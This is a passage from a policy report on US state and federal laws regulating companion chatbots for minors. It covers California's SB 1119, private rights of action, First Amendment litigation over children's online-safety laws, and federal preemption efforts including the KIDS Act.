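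A January 2026 bill in Washington revived the idea in a stronger form, proposing to ban techniques that "prolong an emotional relationship with the user", according to Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026). The legislature kept the ban and listed eight techniques. Oregon took a middle course, barring chatbots from guilt-tripping users who say goodbye and from offering rewards, on any schedule, meant to maximize the time a minor spends with them.

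The weakest version, in Arizona's HB 2311, was nearly the same as the narrow ban on unpredictable rewards that Nebraska, Idaho and Iowa adopted. It would not cover a chatbot that begs a child to stay, because begging does not give the child a reward such as points.

### California after the veto

State senators had also narrowed AB 1064 before it reached Newsom, removing several provisions and limiting it to companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause the most serious harms. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, still asked him to veto it. In its letter, CCIA (2025) welcomed the amendments but objected to vague definitions and "unreasonable knowledge standards".

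The industry mainly argued that a general-purpose assistant could comply only by excluding everyone under 18. For example, a chatbot that gave a teenager ordinary tips on healthy eating might be encouraging an eating disorder the teenager had never mentioned. The coalition also worried about the rule against putting a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy, and gave the example of a seven-year-old who asks about Santa. Supporters had deliberately made the bill broad enough to cover products like the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine had used.

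Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely. His concern was reasonable for the same reason that Connecticut's capability test may lead companies to exclude minors. He also promised to develop another bill in 2026. In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill's sponsor blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. OpenAI's lobbyists were among its opponents, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

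Common Sense Media proposed a ballot initiative that month, and OpenAI followed with its own. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's largely restated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned some AI systems for children. Each provided that the measure with more "yes" votes would prevail. On 9 January 2026, before either reached the ballot, the two organizations merged them into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The merged measure required age assurance and limited emotional manipulation, but it dropped the private right of action that Common Sense Media had proposed. OpenAI hoped other states would use it as a model, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

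Few others liked the compromise. Critics told LAist that once voters approved the measure, the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change it, making it hard to respond to new dangers. Child-safety and civil-society groups wanted the legislature to handle the matter instead. The state's business lobby did too, but for a different reason. CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) argued that all stakeholders would have a say in the legislative process. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the campaign.

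Its framework survived in SB 1119 and the parallel AB 2023, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Legislators also restored a private right of action. The committee's summary of the late-June version shows how much the bill changed before Newsom signed it.

| Provision | Text of 25 June 2026 | Signed law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent audits | Every year, starting 180 days after the attorney general issues rules | First due by 1 January 2029, then usually every two years; smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
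| Lawsuits by families | Over any violation that caused a child actual harm | Only over the crisis protocol, default settings or prohibited replies |
| Memory of earlier chats | Off for all minors unless a parent agrees | Off by default, but companies may leave it on at 16 and 17 with safeguards |
| Alerts to a linked parent | For a substantial risk of any harm the bill covers | For a credible and imminent threat, unless an alert would endanger the child |
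| Time limits | One hour per conversation, two hours a day | One hour per continuous session, two hours a day |

Legislators narrowed the grounds for suing on Friday 28 August, three days before the Assembly passed the bill by 64 votes to 4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak with Newsom the week before the vote, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*, which cites *Politico*. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week, and there is no public evidence that Altman was responsible for the change.

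OpenAI endorsed the bill on the day it passed. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), the company's head of global policy said OpenAI supported the bill because it combined protections with continued access for teenagers and preserved responsible uses of memory. She argued that memory helps a chatbot recognize worrying patterns and support longer learning projects. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to support the bill, which would require its competitors to add some of the protections already in ChatGPT for Teens, a product it had launched thirteen days earlier.

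OpenAI opposed AB 1064 but backed SB 1119, even though SB 1119 has audits and time limits that AB 1064 lacked. The legal standard was probably the important difference for OpenAI. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to prevent harmful replies, so a company can comply and still serve teenagers.

### The right to sue

Legislators have bargained away the private right of action more visibly than any other provision. At least three of the twelve states with companion-chatbot laws let individuals sue:

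- California allows it under SB 243 and, on narrower grounds, under SB 1119.
- Oregon's SB 1546 includes fixed damages, according to Truyo (2026), a company that sells compliance software.
- Washington allows private suits through its general consumer-protection act.

Harris carried all three in 2024. New York's S 9051 is the strictest state law on how a chatbot may behave, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

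Companies say that private suits invite excessive or frivolous litigation. The potential sums explain some of their resistance. Under SB 243, an injured user can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A company that failed to show a break reminder to 100,000 minors could in theory owe $100 million, though few of those minors could prove an injury. Arizona's bill would have capped civil penalties at $500,000, which the company would reach after 500 violations.

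A private right of action can also make later rules harder to pass. According to the California State Assembly, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed a separate chatbot bill partly because of how it would interact with the right to sue under SB 243. Supporters of the right to sue reply that attorneys general may lack the staff to enforce these laws. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told Transformer that attorneys general often have to ask for money.

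Arizona's HB 2311 failed because the right to sue was removed. The bill first passed the House 43–13 in February. The Senate then added privacy provisions, including a ban on requiring digital ID for age checks and a clause against social credit systems, and passed it 28–0 on a second vote, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*. The House approved the final version 35–20, short of the 40 votes it would need to override a veto.

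The bill barred people from suing privately to enforce it or using it to support a private suit under another law. It also barred the attorney general from expanding its requirements through rules or settlements. Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it on 19 June, objecting that it prohibited families from suing, limited their damages and restricted the state's ability to bring cases. Arizona families still have no chatbot law to sue under, and the attorney general must rely on general consumer-protection law.

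## What the courts let stand

Governors rarely veto chatbot bills, so a company that objects to a new law will usually have to fight it in court. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have filed a constitutional challenge to a companion-chatbot law. NetChoice has instead sued over older kinds of rules, challenging California's social media warning labels in October and New York's in November. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports two more suits, against New York's limits on addictive feeds and a Vermont law.

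The lull in lawsuits over chatbot laws may only be because most of the laws take effect in 2027. NetChoice sued Ohio over its social media law just ten days before that law took effect. New York's S 9051 is the most likely to be challenged first, because it is the strictest and applies from the start of January.

Companies have challenged the older laws mainly under the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Those cases are the best available guide to which chatbot rules would survive in court.

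### How a judge chooses a test

Judges uphold many laws that affect speech. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, first asked whether a law affects expression. If it does, judges ask whether it depends on content, meaning it treats speech differently because of its topic or message. The answers determine which test the state must pass.

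| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | The law restricts protected speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to achieve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech regardless of content, or regulates commercial speech such as advertising | An important interest, and a burden on speech not substantially greater than necessary |
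| Disclosure test | The law makes a company state plain facts about what it sells | A reasonable link to a purpose such as preventing deception, and no undue burden |
| Rational basis | The law does not burden speech | A rational link to a legitimate purpose |

Few laws survive strict scrutiny. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The state had admitted it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm.

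The disclosure test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised that losing clients owed no fee to add that those clients might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court allowed it. The required statement must be factual and uncontroversial, but even a true statement can fail the test. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against a California law that made some pregnancy centers announce, in as many as 13 languages, that they were not licensed medical facilities. The Court found that the state had shown only a hypothetical problem and that the requirement was too burdensome.

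A company can also lose before a judge applies any of these tests. It may challenge a law as applied to its own product, or it may bring a facial challenge, which attacks the law as a whole. Since *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a facial challenger must establish everything the law covers and show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. A challenger to New York's S 9051 would need evidence about companion apps, general-purpose assistants and homework tutors, so the law is harder to strike down as a whole because of the same breadth that makes it burdensome.

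Finally, courts can strike down a law that is too vague for companies to tell what it forbids. Judges are stricter when the uncertainty might lead people to hold back lawful speech.

### Where the older laws stand

Most of the rulings so far are interim. Judges decide whether a state may enforce its law while the case continues, based partly on which side they think is likely to win.

| Law | Latest ruling | Result | Status |
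| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas age checks for pornography | Supreme Court, June 2025 | Texas won | Binding precedent |
| California limits on addictive feeds | Ninth Circuit, September 2025 | California mostly won | Interim |
| Colorado warning labels | District court, November 2025 | Blocked | Interim |
| Virginia one-hour limit on social media | District court, February 2026 | Blocked | Interim, on appeal |
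| California design code | Ninth Circuit, March 2026 | Partly blocked | Interim |
| Ohio parental consent for social media | Sixth Circuit, June 2026 | Ohio won | Final, unless a higher ruling reverses it |
| Texas app-store age checks | Supreme Court, July 2026 | Texas may enforce the law for now | Interim |
| Georgia parental consent for social media | Eleventh Circuit, October 2026 | Georgia won | Interim |
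| Texas content filtering for minors | Fifth Circuit, October 2026 | The full court will rehear the case | Interim |

The states' recent run of victories began with *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites 6–3. Because the law applies to sites based on their sexual content, it would normally face strict scrutiny. But states may keep minors from material that is obscene for minors, and the majority saw age checks as an ordinary way to do that. Although adults have a right to see much of that material, the majority considered the burden on them incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny.

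That reasoning helps a state that wants to keep explicit sexual content from minors. It gives weaker support to age checks on a general-purpose assistant, since most of the answers a 15-year-old would seek from it are lawful for her to read. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, however, see the same approach spreading beyond pornography and cite the Ohio ruling as an example.

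### Ohio's divided judges

In 2025 a district judge permanently blocked Ohio's parental-consent law for social media. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision two to one in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026) and ordered judgment for the state, but the judges each gave different reasons.

- Judge Clay found the law content-based, partly because it exempts some news sites, and applied strict scrutiny. In his view the law passed.
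- Judge Batchelder doubted that strict scrutiny was appropriate but did not decide the question, because NetChoice had not done the work that a facial challenge requires.
- Judge Ritz, dissenting, applied strict scrutiny and found that the law failed. A parent consents only once, he pointed out, after which the child can use the site without further oversight.

So no majority held that a parental-consent rule can survive strict scrutiny. Clay's argument also depended on evidence that states do not yet have for chatbots. He distinguished *Brown* by pointing to the Surgeon General's findings on social media and depression. Batchelder cited a study that linked Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges to a 9% rise in depression over the baseline and a 12% rise in anxiety. Nobody has published anything comparable on companion chatbots. The Jed Foundation's survey shows only a correlation,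 and the deaths that moved legislators are individual cases.

Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice could not assert the rights of its members' young users. Clay reasoned that the companies profit from holding children's attention, even when doing so harms the children. If other courts followed this view, a chatbot company would have to rely on its own right to speak, which is harder to claim when no employee wrote the words. Teenagers could still sue for themselves, as two did over Texas's app-store law.

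Legal scholar Calvert argues in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (2026) that the Ohio ruling should not stand. NetChoice plans to ask the Supreme Court to review it. An October filing argued that the law "restricts access to massive quantities of constitutionally protected speech", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026). If the justices took the case in the first half of 2027, they would probably rule by the summer of 2028, in time to affect chatbot laws within the forecast period.

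### Texas and Georgia

A district judge blocked Texas's app-store law in December 2025. A Fifth Circuit panel lifted the block while the appeal continues, in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). Two of the three judges reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even if the app is free, because users give their data in exchange, so intermediate scrutiny was the most demanding test that could apply. The third judge agreed with the result but did not join that reasoning.

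Texas could make the same argument about signing up for a chatbot, but the argument would be harder to extend to the conversation that follows, which usually isn't an offer to sell anything. An article in The Washington Times (2026) warned that treating app stores as commercial speech could change how judges treat much of the internet.

The Supreme Court then refused to restore the block. Its one-sentence order in *Computer & Communications Indus. Assn. v. Paxton* (2026) contains no reasons, so it sets no rule for other cases. Such an order also doesn't show that the justices think a law is valid. In 2025, for example, Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted to leave a Mississippi social media law in force for the time being, although he thought enforcing it would probably violate the First Amendment. CCIA (2026), one of the challengers in Texas, expected a further hearing in August, but no final ruling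 appears to have followed.

Georgia's victory in October also left open whether its parental-consent law passes strict or intermediate scrutiny. The Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge because NetChoice had not shown the full range of what the law covers, according to extracts from the opinion published by Reason. NetChoice could return with better evidence, or with a challenge limited to particular companies.

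The Georgia case also left open whether "commercially reasonable" is too vague a standard for age checks. The district judge had found that it was, and the appeals court rejected that finding only because NetChoice had never made the argument. Colorado's and Georgia's chatbot laws use the same phrase, so a company could challenge them on that ground.

Many of the twelve states with companion-chatbot laws are also outside the circuits that issued these rulings. None is in the Fifth or Sixth Circuit, and only Georgia is in the Eleventh. Five (California, Hawaii, Idaho, Oregon and Washington) are in the Ninth.

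A second Texas case may be more relevant to chatbots because it concerns what minors can read. In July 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel partly upheld a block on a law requiring companies to filter content for underage users, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*. In October the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion (Fifth Circuit, *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, 2026).

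### The mixed message from California

In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the block on California's design code as a whole and on its age-estimation requirement, because NetChoice had not produced enough evidence for a facial challenge. The court kept blocking the rules that restrict the use of children's data and "dark patterns", or manipulative designs, because their wording was too vague. A duty to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material remains blocked on free-speech grounds, as it has been since an earlier round of the case.

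Commentators read the result in opposite ways. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California's Kids Code Once Again* (2026) treats it as a defeat for the state. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026), an adviser to Common Sense Media emphasizes how much of the earlier injunction the judges threw out. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, is more accurate for anyone advising a company. It notes that the injunction is narrower but still blocks several of the most consequential provisions.

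The reason a court blocked a provision matters more to legislators than how many provisions were blocked or upheld. A legislature can fix a vague provision by rewriting it. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* argues that California could keep its ban on manipulation by wording it more clearly, and that newer design codes in other states already avoid the terms at issue. Clearer wording would not save the risk-assessment duty, because the objection is to making companies judge which material might harm children.

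The judges also made a law's definition of the companies it covers somewhat easier to defend. They reasoned that a test based on the number of children in an audience need not depend on content. In the 2025 case on addictive feeds, another panel held that a focus on social media did not by itself make a law content-based. Companion-chatbot definitions are harder to defend, because many depend on whether the software sustains a human-like relationship, and a judge can hardly decide that without looking at what it writes.

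### Warning labels

States have fared worst in court when they have tried to make companies display health warnings. An injunction still blocks Colorado's social media labels, and challenges are pending in California, Minnesota and New York. NetChoice argues that California's law would make companies "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. It makes the same objection to Minnesota's labels, which appear at login. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) reports that the group calls New York's labels "state-scripted" messages that discourage people from using lawful services.

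Scientists disagree much less about smoking than about social media, which weakens the states' best reply, that cigarette packets have carried warnings for decades. Even Ohio's own evidence included a study reporting considerable uncertainty about how social media affects well-being. Ohio still won, because a state can regulate on disputed evidence. The uncertainty is a more serious problem under the disclosure test, where courts consider whether the message itself is uncontroversial.

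Texas's pornography law is a useful comparison because it originally required both age checks and health warnings. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit allowed the age checks but kept the warnings blocked. The Supreme Court's later decision concerned only the age checks.

### Whether a chatbot's reply is speech

If a chatbot's words are not speech, a state could regulate them much as it regulates car brakes, and most of the difficulties above would disappear. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who represents families, argues in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that the output is not meant to communicate a person's thoughts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody* when she asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI, rather than a person, make its content moderation decisions.

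The strongest argument for protecting chatbot output is that Americans have a right to receive information as well as to express it. A teenager who asks a chatbot about abortion or the Iraq War is using that right whether or not a human wrote the reply. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that denying protection would permit "any manner of viewpoint based restrictions". A state could, for example, forbid chatbots to criticize its governor. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that governments could use control over AI to rewrite the past.

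Thayer (2026) takes a middle position in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He argues that chatbots resemble interactive services more than public squares and so deserve weaker First Amendment protection, which would permit age checks, parental oversight and transparency rules.

Only one judge in the chatbot lawsuits has faced the question of whether chatbot output is protected speech, and that judge, in the *Garcia* case against Character.AI, declined to settle it. Most courts will probably protect a good deal of chatbot output, if only for the sake of readers. Letting a state censor political answers would be obviously dangerous, and a judge can uphold a child-safety rule without ruling that the output is unprotected.

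### A plain fact or a contested warning

A notice that the user is talking with an AI is much closer to a plain fact than to a health warning. A user who mistakes a chatbot for a person has been deceived in just the way the disclosure test is meant to prevent. California's and Oregon's rule for adults fits the test especially well because it applies only to chatbots that could pass for human.

Repeated notices are a little more vulnerable to challenge. FIRE, a free-speech group, includes AI reminders among its objections to New York's chatbot rules. A company could point to the Reddit posters who knew their companions were artificial, and question whether an hourly reminder prevents any deception. It could also compare the reminder to a law making publishers print "this is fiction" at the top of every page of a novel. The state would answer that minors forget or become absorbed, and that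 one line an hour is a small burden. That answer should usually be enough, though Washington's hourly rule is easier to challenge than the three-hour rules.

Some notices do more than state facts. Those in California and Oregon suggest taking a break, which is advice. SB 243's warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors comes closer to the social media labels, because it implies a judgment about harm. A judge could block that warning and leave the rest of the notice in place.

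### Whether a ban on flattery is about speech or design

New York's ban on flattery regulates both speech and product design, but a court would probably treat it as a rule about speech. The state's best argument is that it regulates a product tuned to keep children talking. The rule applies to praise on any subject, whether for a poem or a maths answer. The state might add that a company has no message it wants to express when its software tells millions of children they are brilliant.

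The company would reply that nobody can tell flattery from accurate feedback without reading the words, which suggests that strict scrutiny applies. New York would then have to explain why a milder rule, such as California's limit on disproportionate praise or a setting that parents control, would not be enough. The law's ban on personal opinions is even harder to defend, because opinions are among the kinds of speech the First Amendment protects most strongly.

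New York's ban on flattery doesn't define the term, so it can also be challenged as vague unless the attorney general issues regulations with examples before anyone sues. In the Ohio case, Clay gave examples of terms that courts had previously found too subjective, including "controversial" and not "aesthetically pleasing" in bans on advertisements.

Other engagement rules look more like rules about design if an inspector can check compliance without reading the conversation. For example, an inspector can count push notifications, time a session or look for a reward schedule in the code. A rule against guilt-tripping a user who says goodnight would restrict what the chatbot says, but the category is narrow and the state can describe it precisely. A chatbot that asks a child for gifts or purchases is proposing a transaction, so under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning a rule against that would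 face only intermediate scrutiny.

### The legal risk of each rule

The last column gives a rough estimate of the chance that a judge would block a typical version of the rule if a company sued. Low means less than 20%, moderate 20% to 50%, and high more than 50%.

| Rule | Likely test | Weakest point | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-human disclosure | Disclosure test | Frequent reminders; added warnings about harm | Low |
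| Crisis protocol | Disclosure test for the referral; perhaps strict scrutiny for limits on replies | Bans that also cover ordinary discussion of suicide | Low |
| Limits on sexual content | Intermediate for explicit material; strict for milder romance | Phrases such as "suggestive dialogue" | Low for explicit material, moderate for romance |
| Limits on rewards and notifications | Intermediate | Vague wording | Moderate |
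| Limits on emotional manipulation | Strict | Depends on the chatbot's words | Moderate for guilt-tripping, high for flattery and opinions |
| Parental tools | Intermediate | Time limits that apply by default | Low for optional tools, moderate for default time limits |
| Age assurance | Intermediate or strict, depending on the court | Adults must prove their age to reach lawful speech | Moderate |
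| Risk assessment and audit | Strict if companies must judge harmful content | The blocked duty in California's design code | Moderate |
| Exclusion of minors | Strict | Milder rules are available | High |
| Ban on posing as a professional | Intermediate or lighter | Bans on merely implied relationships | Low |

Crisis protocols are safer from legal challenge than they may look, even though they govern what a chatbot says about a particular subject, because a hotline number is factual information and states have a compelling interest in preventing children's suicides. The wording of a law still matters. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld a ban on assisting it. A law against giving a suicidal teenager instructions is therefore easier to defend than one against every reply that might encourage self-harm. FIRE objects to a New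 York bill, S 5668, that would shut certain companion chatbots down for 24 hours after a user mentions possible self-harm. A shutdown would burden far more speech than a referral does, and could cut a teenager off during a crisis.

California's default time limits are the part of SB 1119 most vulnerable to a legal challenge. The judge who blocked Virginia's one-hour limit on social media asked whether less restrictive alternatives existed, as strict scrutiny requires. California could distinguish its own limit by arguing that a chatbot is a single product, while social media gives a child access to millions of speakers. But its limit shares the Virginia rule's main defect, because it cuts off conversations about algebra as well as romantic ones.

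SB 1119's risk assessments have a different problem, because they resemble the duty that courts blocked in California's design code. California can argue that a chatbot company is testing its own product, whereas a social network would be judging other people's posts. That argument is good, and it would be stronger if the law covered only dangers such as instructions for self-harm.

Courts could uphold or strike down age-assurance requirements. NetChoice argues that Ohio's law makes everyone hand over sensitive personal data to access speech. That objection is stronger against New York, which requires checks before an adult can use features of an ordinary assistant, than against California, which relies on a signal from the user's device. An appeals court has let Florida enforce its ban on social media accounts for children under 14 while that case continues, but a ban on chatbots for everyone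 under 18 would also cover older teenagers, who have a stronger claim to read and ask what they like.

### Whom an injunction protects

A company that successfully challenges a law may win relief only for itself. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not block a policy for people who are not part of the case. The Fifth Circuit judges concluded that any injunction against Texas's app-store law should cover only the plaintiffs and identified CCIA members. Ritz, who would have struck down Ohio's law, would have protected only NetChoice's members. If Google sued and won, a small companion app could therefore still have to follow a rule that no longer applied to Google.

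A company usually challenges a law by suing the official who enforces it, but an order against an attorney general does not necessarily stop a family from suing under a private right of action. Where only private people can enforce a law, there may be no official to sue in advance. That may be why Utah left its app-store law to private lawsuits. A chatbot law enforced the same way would be harder to block before it took effect, although a company could still raise the First Amendment in its defence once a family sued.

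## Congress, the White House and federal override of state law

Congress could override a state chatbot law even if that law survives every First Amendment challenge. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so a single act could block a dozen states' chatbot rules or apply the mildest of them nationwide. As of early December 2026, Congress appears to have done neither.

### Floors and ceilings

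Congress can preempt state law expressly, with a clause that bars states from regulating a subject. If an act has no such clause, or overrides only state laws that "conflict" with it, judges must decide which state laws conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) describes two kinds of conflict, one where nobody can obey both laws and one where the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to do.

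Suppose Congress required chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they are talking with an AI. If the federal rule were a floor, Washington State could keep its hourly reminder, and companies could obey both laws by reminding minors there every hour. If it were a ceiling, no state could require more than the three-hour reminder, so Washington could not enforce its hourly rule. Minors in states with no chatbot law would gain the three-hour reminder either way.

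A federal ceiling could make some rules spread and others stall at the same time. If Congress required only notices and hotline referrals and barred states from adding anything, those two rules would apply nationwide, and no state could enforce limits on emotional manipulation.

### What the executive order exempts

Two attempts in Congress to override state AI laws had failed by December 2025, after a backlash from child-safety advocates, artists and state lawmakers, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*. Republicans had been circulating new preemption language only weeks earlier (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). A president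 cannot cancel state laws by order, so this one directs federal agencies to pressure the states.

| Section | What the order directs | Exception for child safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | The US attorney general must set up a task force to sue over state AI laws | None |
| 4 | The Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state AI laws | None |
| 5 | States with such laws lose some broadband money, and agencies must consider conditions on other grants | None |
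| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission must consider a disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws | None |
| 7 | The Federal Trade Commission must explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI alter truthful outputs | None |
| 8 | White House advisers must draft a bill to override conflicting state AI laws | The draft may not override "otherwise lawful" child-safety protections |

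The exception therefore covers only the proposed legislation. It does not protect a state's chatbot law from a federal lawsuit, or the state's grants. Even in section 8 it is limited, because the administration could argue that a law violates the First Amendment and so is not "otherwise lawful". Congress can also ignore the advisers' draft.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had said of child safety, "We're not pushing back on that." *Trump's AI Executive Order Sticks it to Parents, Families, and States*, by PACT, a group that campaigns against child exploitation, correctly points out that the order does not promise to spare child-safety laws from lawsuits. So far, the administration does not seem to have sued over a companion-chatbot law.

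The funding conditions could weaken a law without a judge's involvement. Agencies may consider offering a grant to a state that agrees not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. The law would stay on the books and still count as unblocked, but companies could ignore it. States do not seem deterred. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly regulating AI, and at least thirteen enacted a chatbot bill during the year.

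### The KIDS Act

The House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, HR 7757, on 29 June 2026 by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). House leaders used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so the bill passed with eleven votes to spare. Most of it concerns social media, games, pornography and children's data, but one part, the SAFE BOTs Act, covers chatbots.

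The text in the Congressional Record (2026) defines a chatbot as any AI system marketed to consumers that holds a conversation, which includes general-purpose assistants. It leaves out a chat function that is incidental to a website's main purpose. For users under 17, a company would have to:

- disclose that the chatbot is an AI at the start of the first interaction, and again whenever the user asks
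- give crisis-hotline details when the user raises suicide
- advise a break after three hours of continuous use
- stop the chatbot from falsely claiming to be a licensed professional
- keep reasonable policies on sexual exploitation, gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol

If Leah, the 15-year-old, spent her long evening in a state with no chatbot law of its own, she might see no AI notice, because the one required notice could have appeared months earlier, when she first used the app. She would get a hotline number at 9:20 and a suggestion to take a break at 10. The written sexual scene would probably be lawful, because the bill defines sexual exploitation by reference to federal crimes such as enticement and child pornography. The chatbot could still beg her not to leave. The chatbot part of the bill contains no parental controls, although Roll Call listed chatbots among the products that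 would get new ones.

The bill is stronger than several state laws in one respect, because it applies when a company knows "or should have known" that a user is a minor. The Congressional Research Service expects courts to ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned. A minor who registered as a 22-year-old and then mentioned tenth-grade homework would probably be protected under the bill, but probably not under California's 2025 law.

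The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could enforce the act, but families could not sue under it. The act would also require a four-year federal study of chatbots and minors' mental health. States could use such evidence in court, but the study would not produce it until after 2028.

### The Senate's bills

On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee advanced four bills by voice vote: two on chatbots, one on AI toys, and the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reported that a bill on age checks for pornography sites did not advance because too few members were present. The Senate's chatbot bills differ considerably from the House's.

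| Bill | Main chatbot provisions | Age checks and enforcement | Progress by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KIDS Act | Notice, hotline details, break reminder, no false claims to be a licensed professional | Company "should have known" the user's age; FTC and state attorneys general enforce | Passed the House |
| CHATBOT Act | Parental controls and privacy protections | Gives parents control over teenagers' access | Passed a Senate committee |
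| Youth AI Privacy Act | Limits on manipulative design, on advertising and on training with minors' data | Committee removed families' right to sue | Passed a Senate committee |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | No companion chatbots for minors | Users must prove their age | Neither chamber has passed it |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Safety by design, parental settings, independent audits, no advertising aimed at children | Uses a digital signal that a user is or isn't 18 | Introduced in June |

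The Youth AI Privacy Act is the closest federal equivalent of the state limits on manipulation. Its sponsor, Senator Ed Markey, described the committee's vote as unanimous in his office's *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The bill lost its private right of action in exchange for passage, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). State legislators also give up that provision more often than any other when they negotiate.

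Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, unveiled the *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) in June. Like California's SB 1119, it would require audits and use age signals. Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced another bipartisan bill in July. It would ban chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

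Any of these bills could change its effect on state law late in the process, as the KIDS Act did. The version that a House committee passed in March, on a party-line vote, overrode state law much more broadly. AAJ (2026), the trial lawyers' association, said its overlapping preemption clauses and weak standards would create "an unprecedented shield for the technology industry". Trial lawyers have an interest in keeping lawsuits against the industry possible, but many Democrats had similar worries. A week before the floor vote, the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed to let states set stricter rules than the federal ones.

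The final text overrides a state law only to the extent that that law conflicts with the act. States may give minors "greater protection", and their contract, tort and product-liability laws remain in force.

### The duty of care

The main obstacle to the KIDS Act's chatbot rules is a disagreement about social media. Both chambers have a version of KOSA. The Senate version would make platforms "exercise reasonable care" in designing features to prevent harms including eating disorders, depression, anxiety and compulsive use. The House version would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" covering a shorter list of harms: physical threats, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and deceptive financial practices.

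For example, a video app might start the next clip automatically and keep a 14-year-old awake until 3 a.m. Under the Senate bill, a regulator could ask whether the company took reasonable care to prevent compulsive use when it designed the feature. Under the House bill, the company would have to offer controls over the feature but would have no general duty to prevent compulsive use.

Neither standard would have much effect on a typical chatbot. The House version of KOSA covers platforms whose main purpose is sharing users' content and whose users can search for and follow one another. That definition clearly excludes ChatGPT, but it might include an app where users publish characters for one another.

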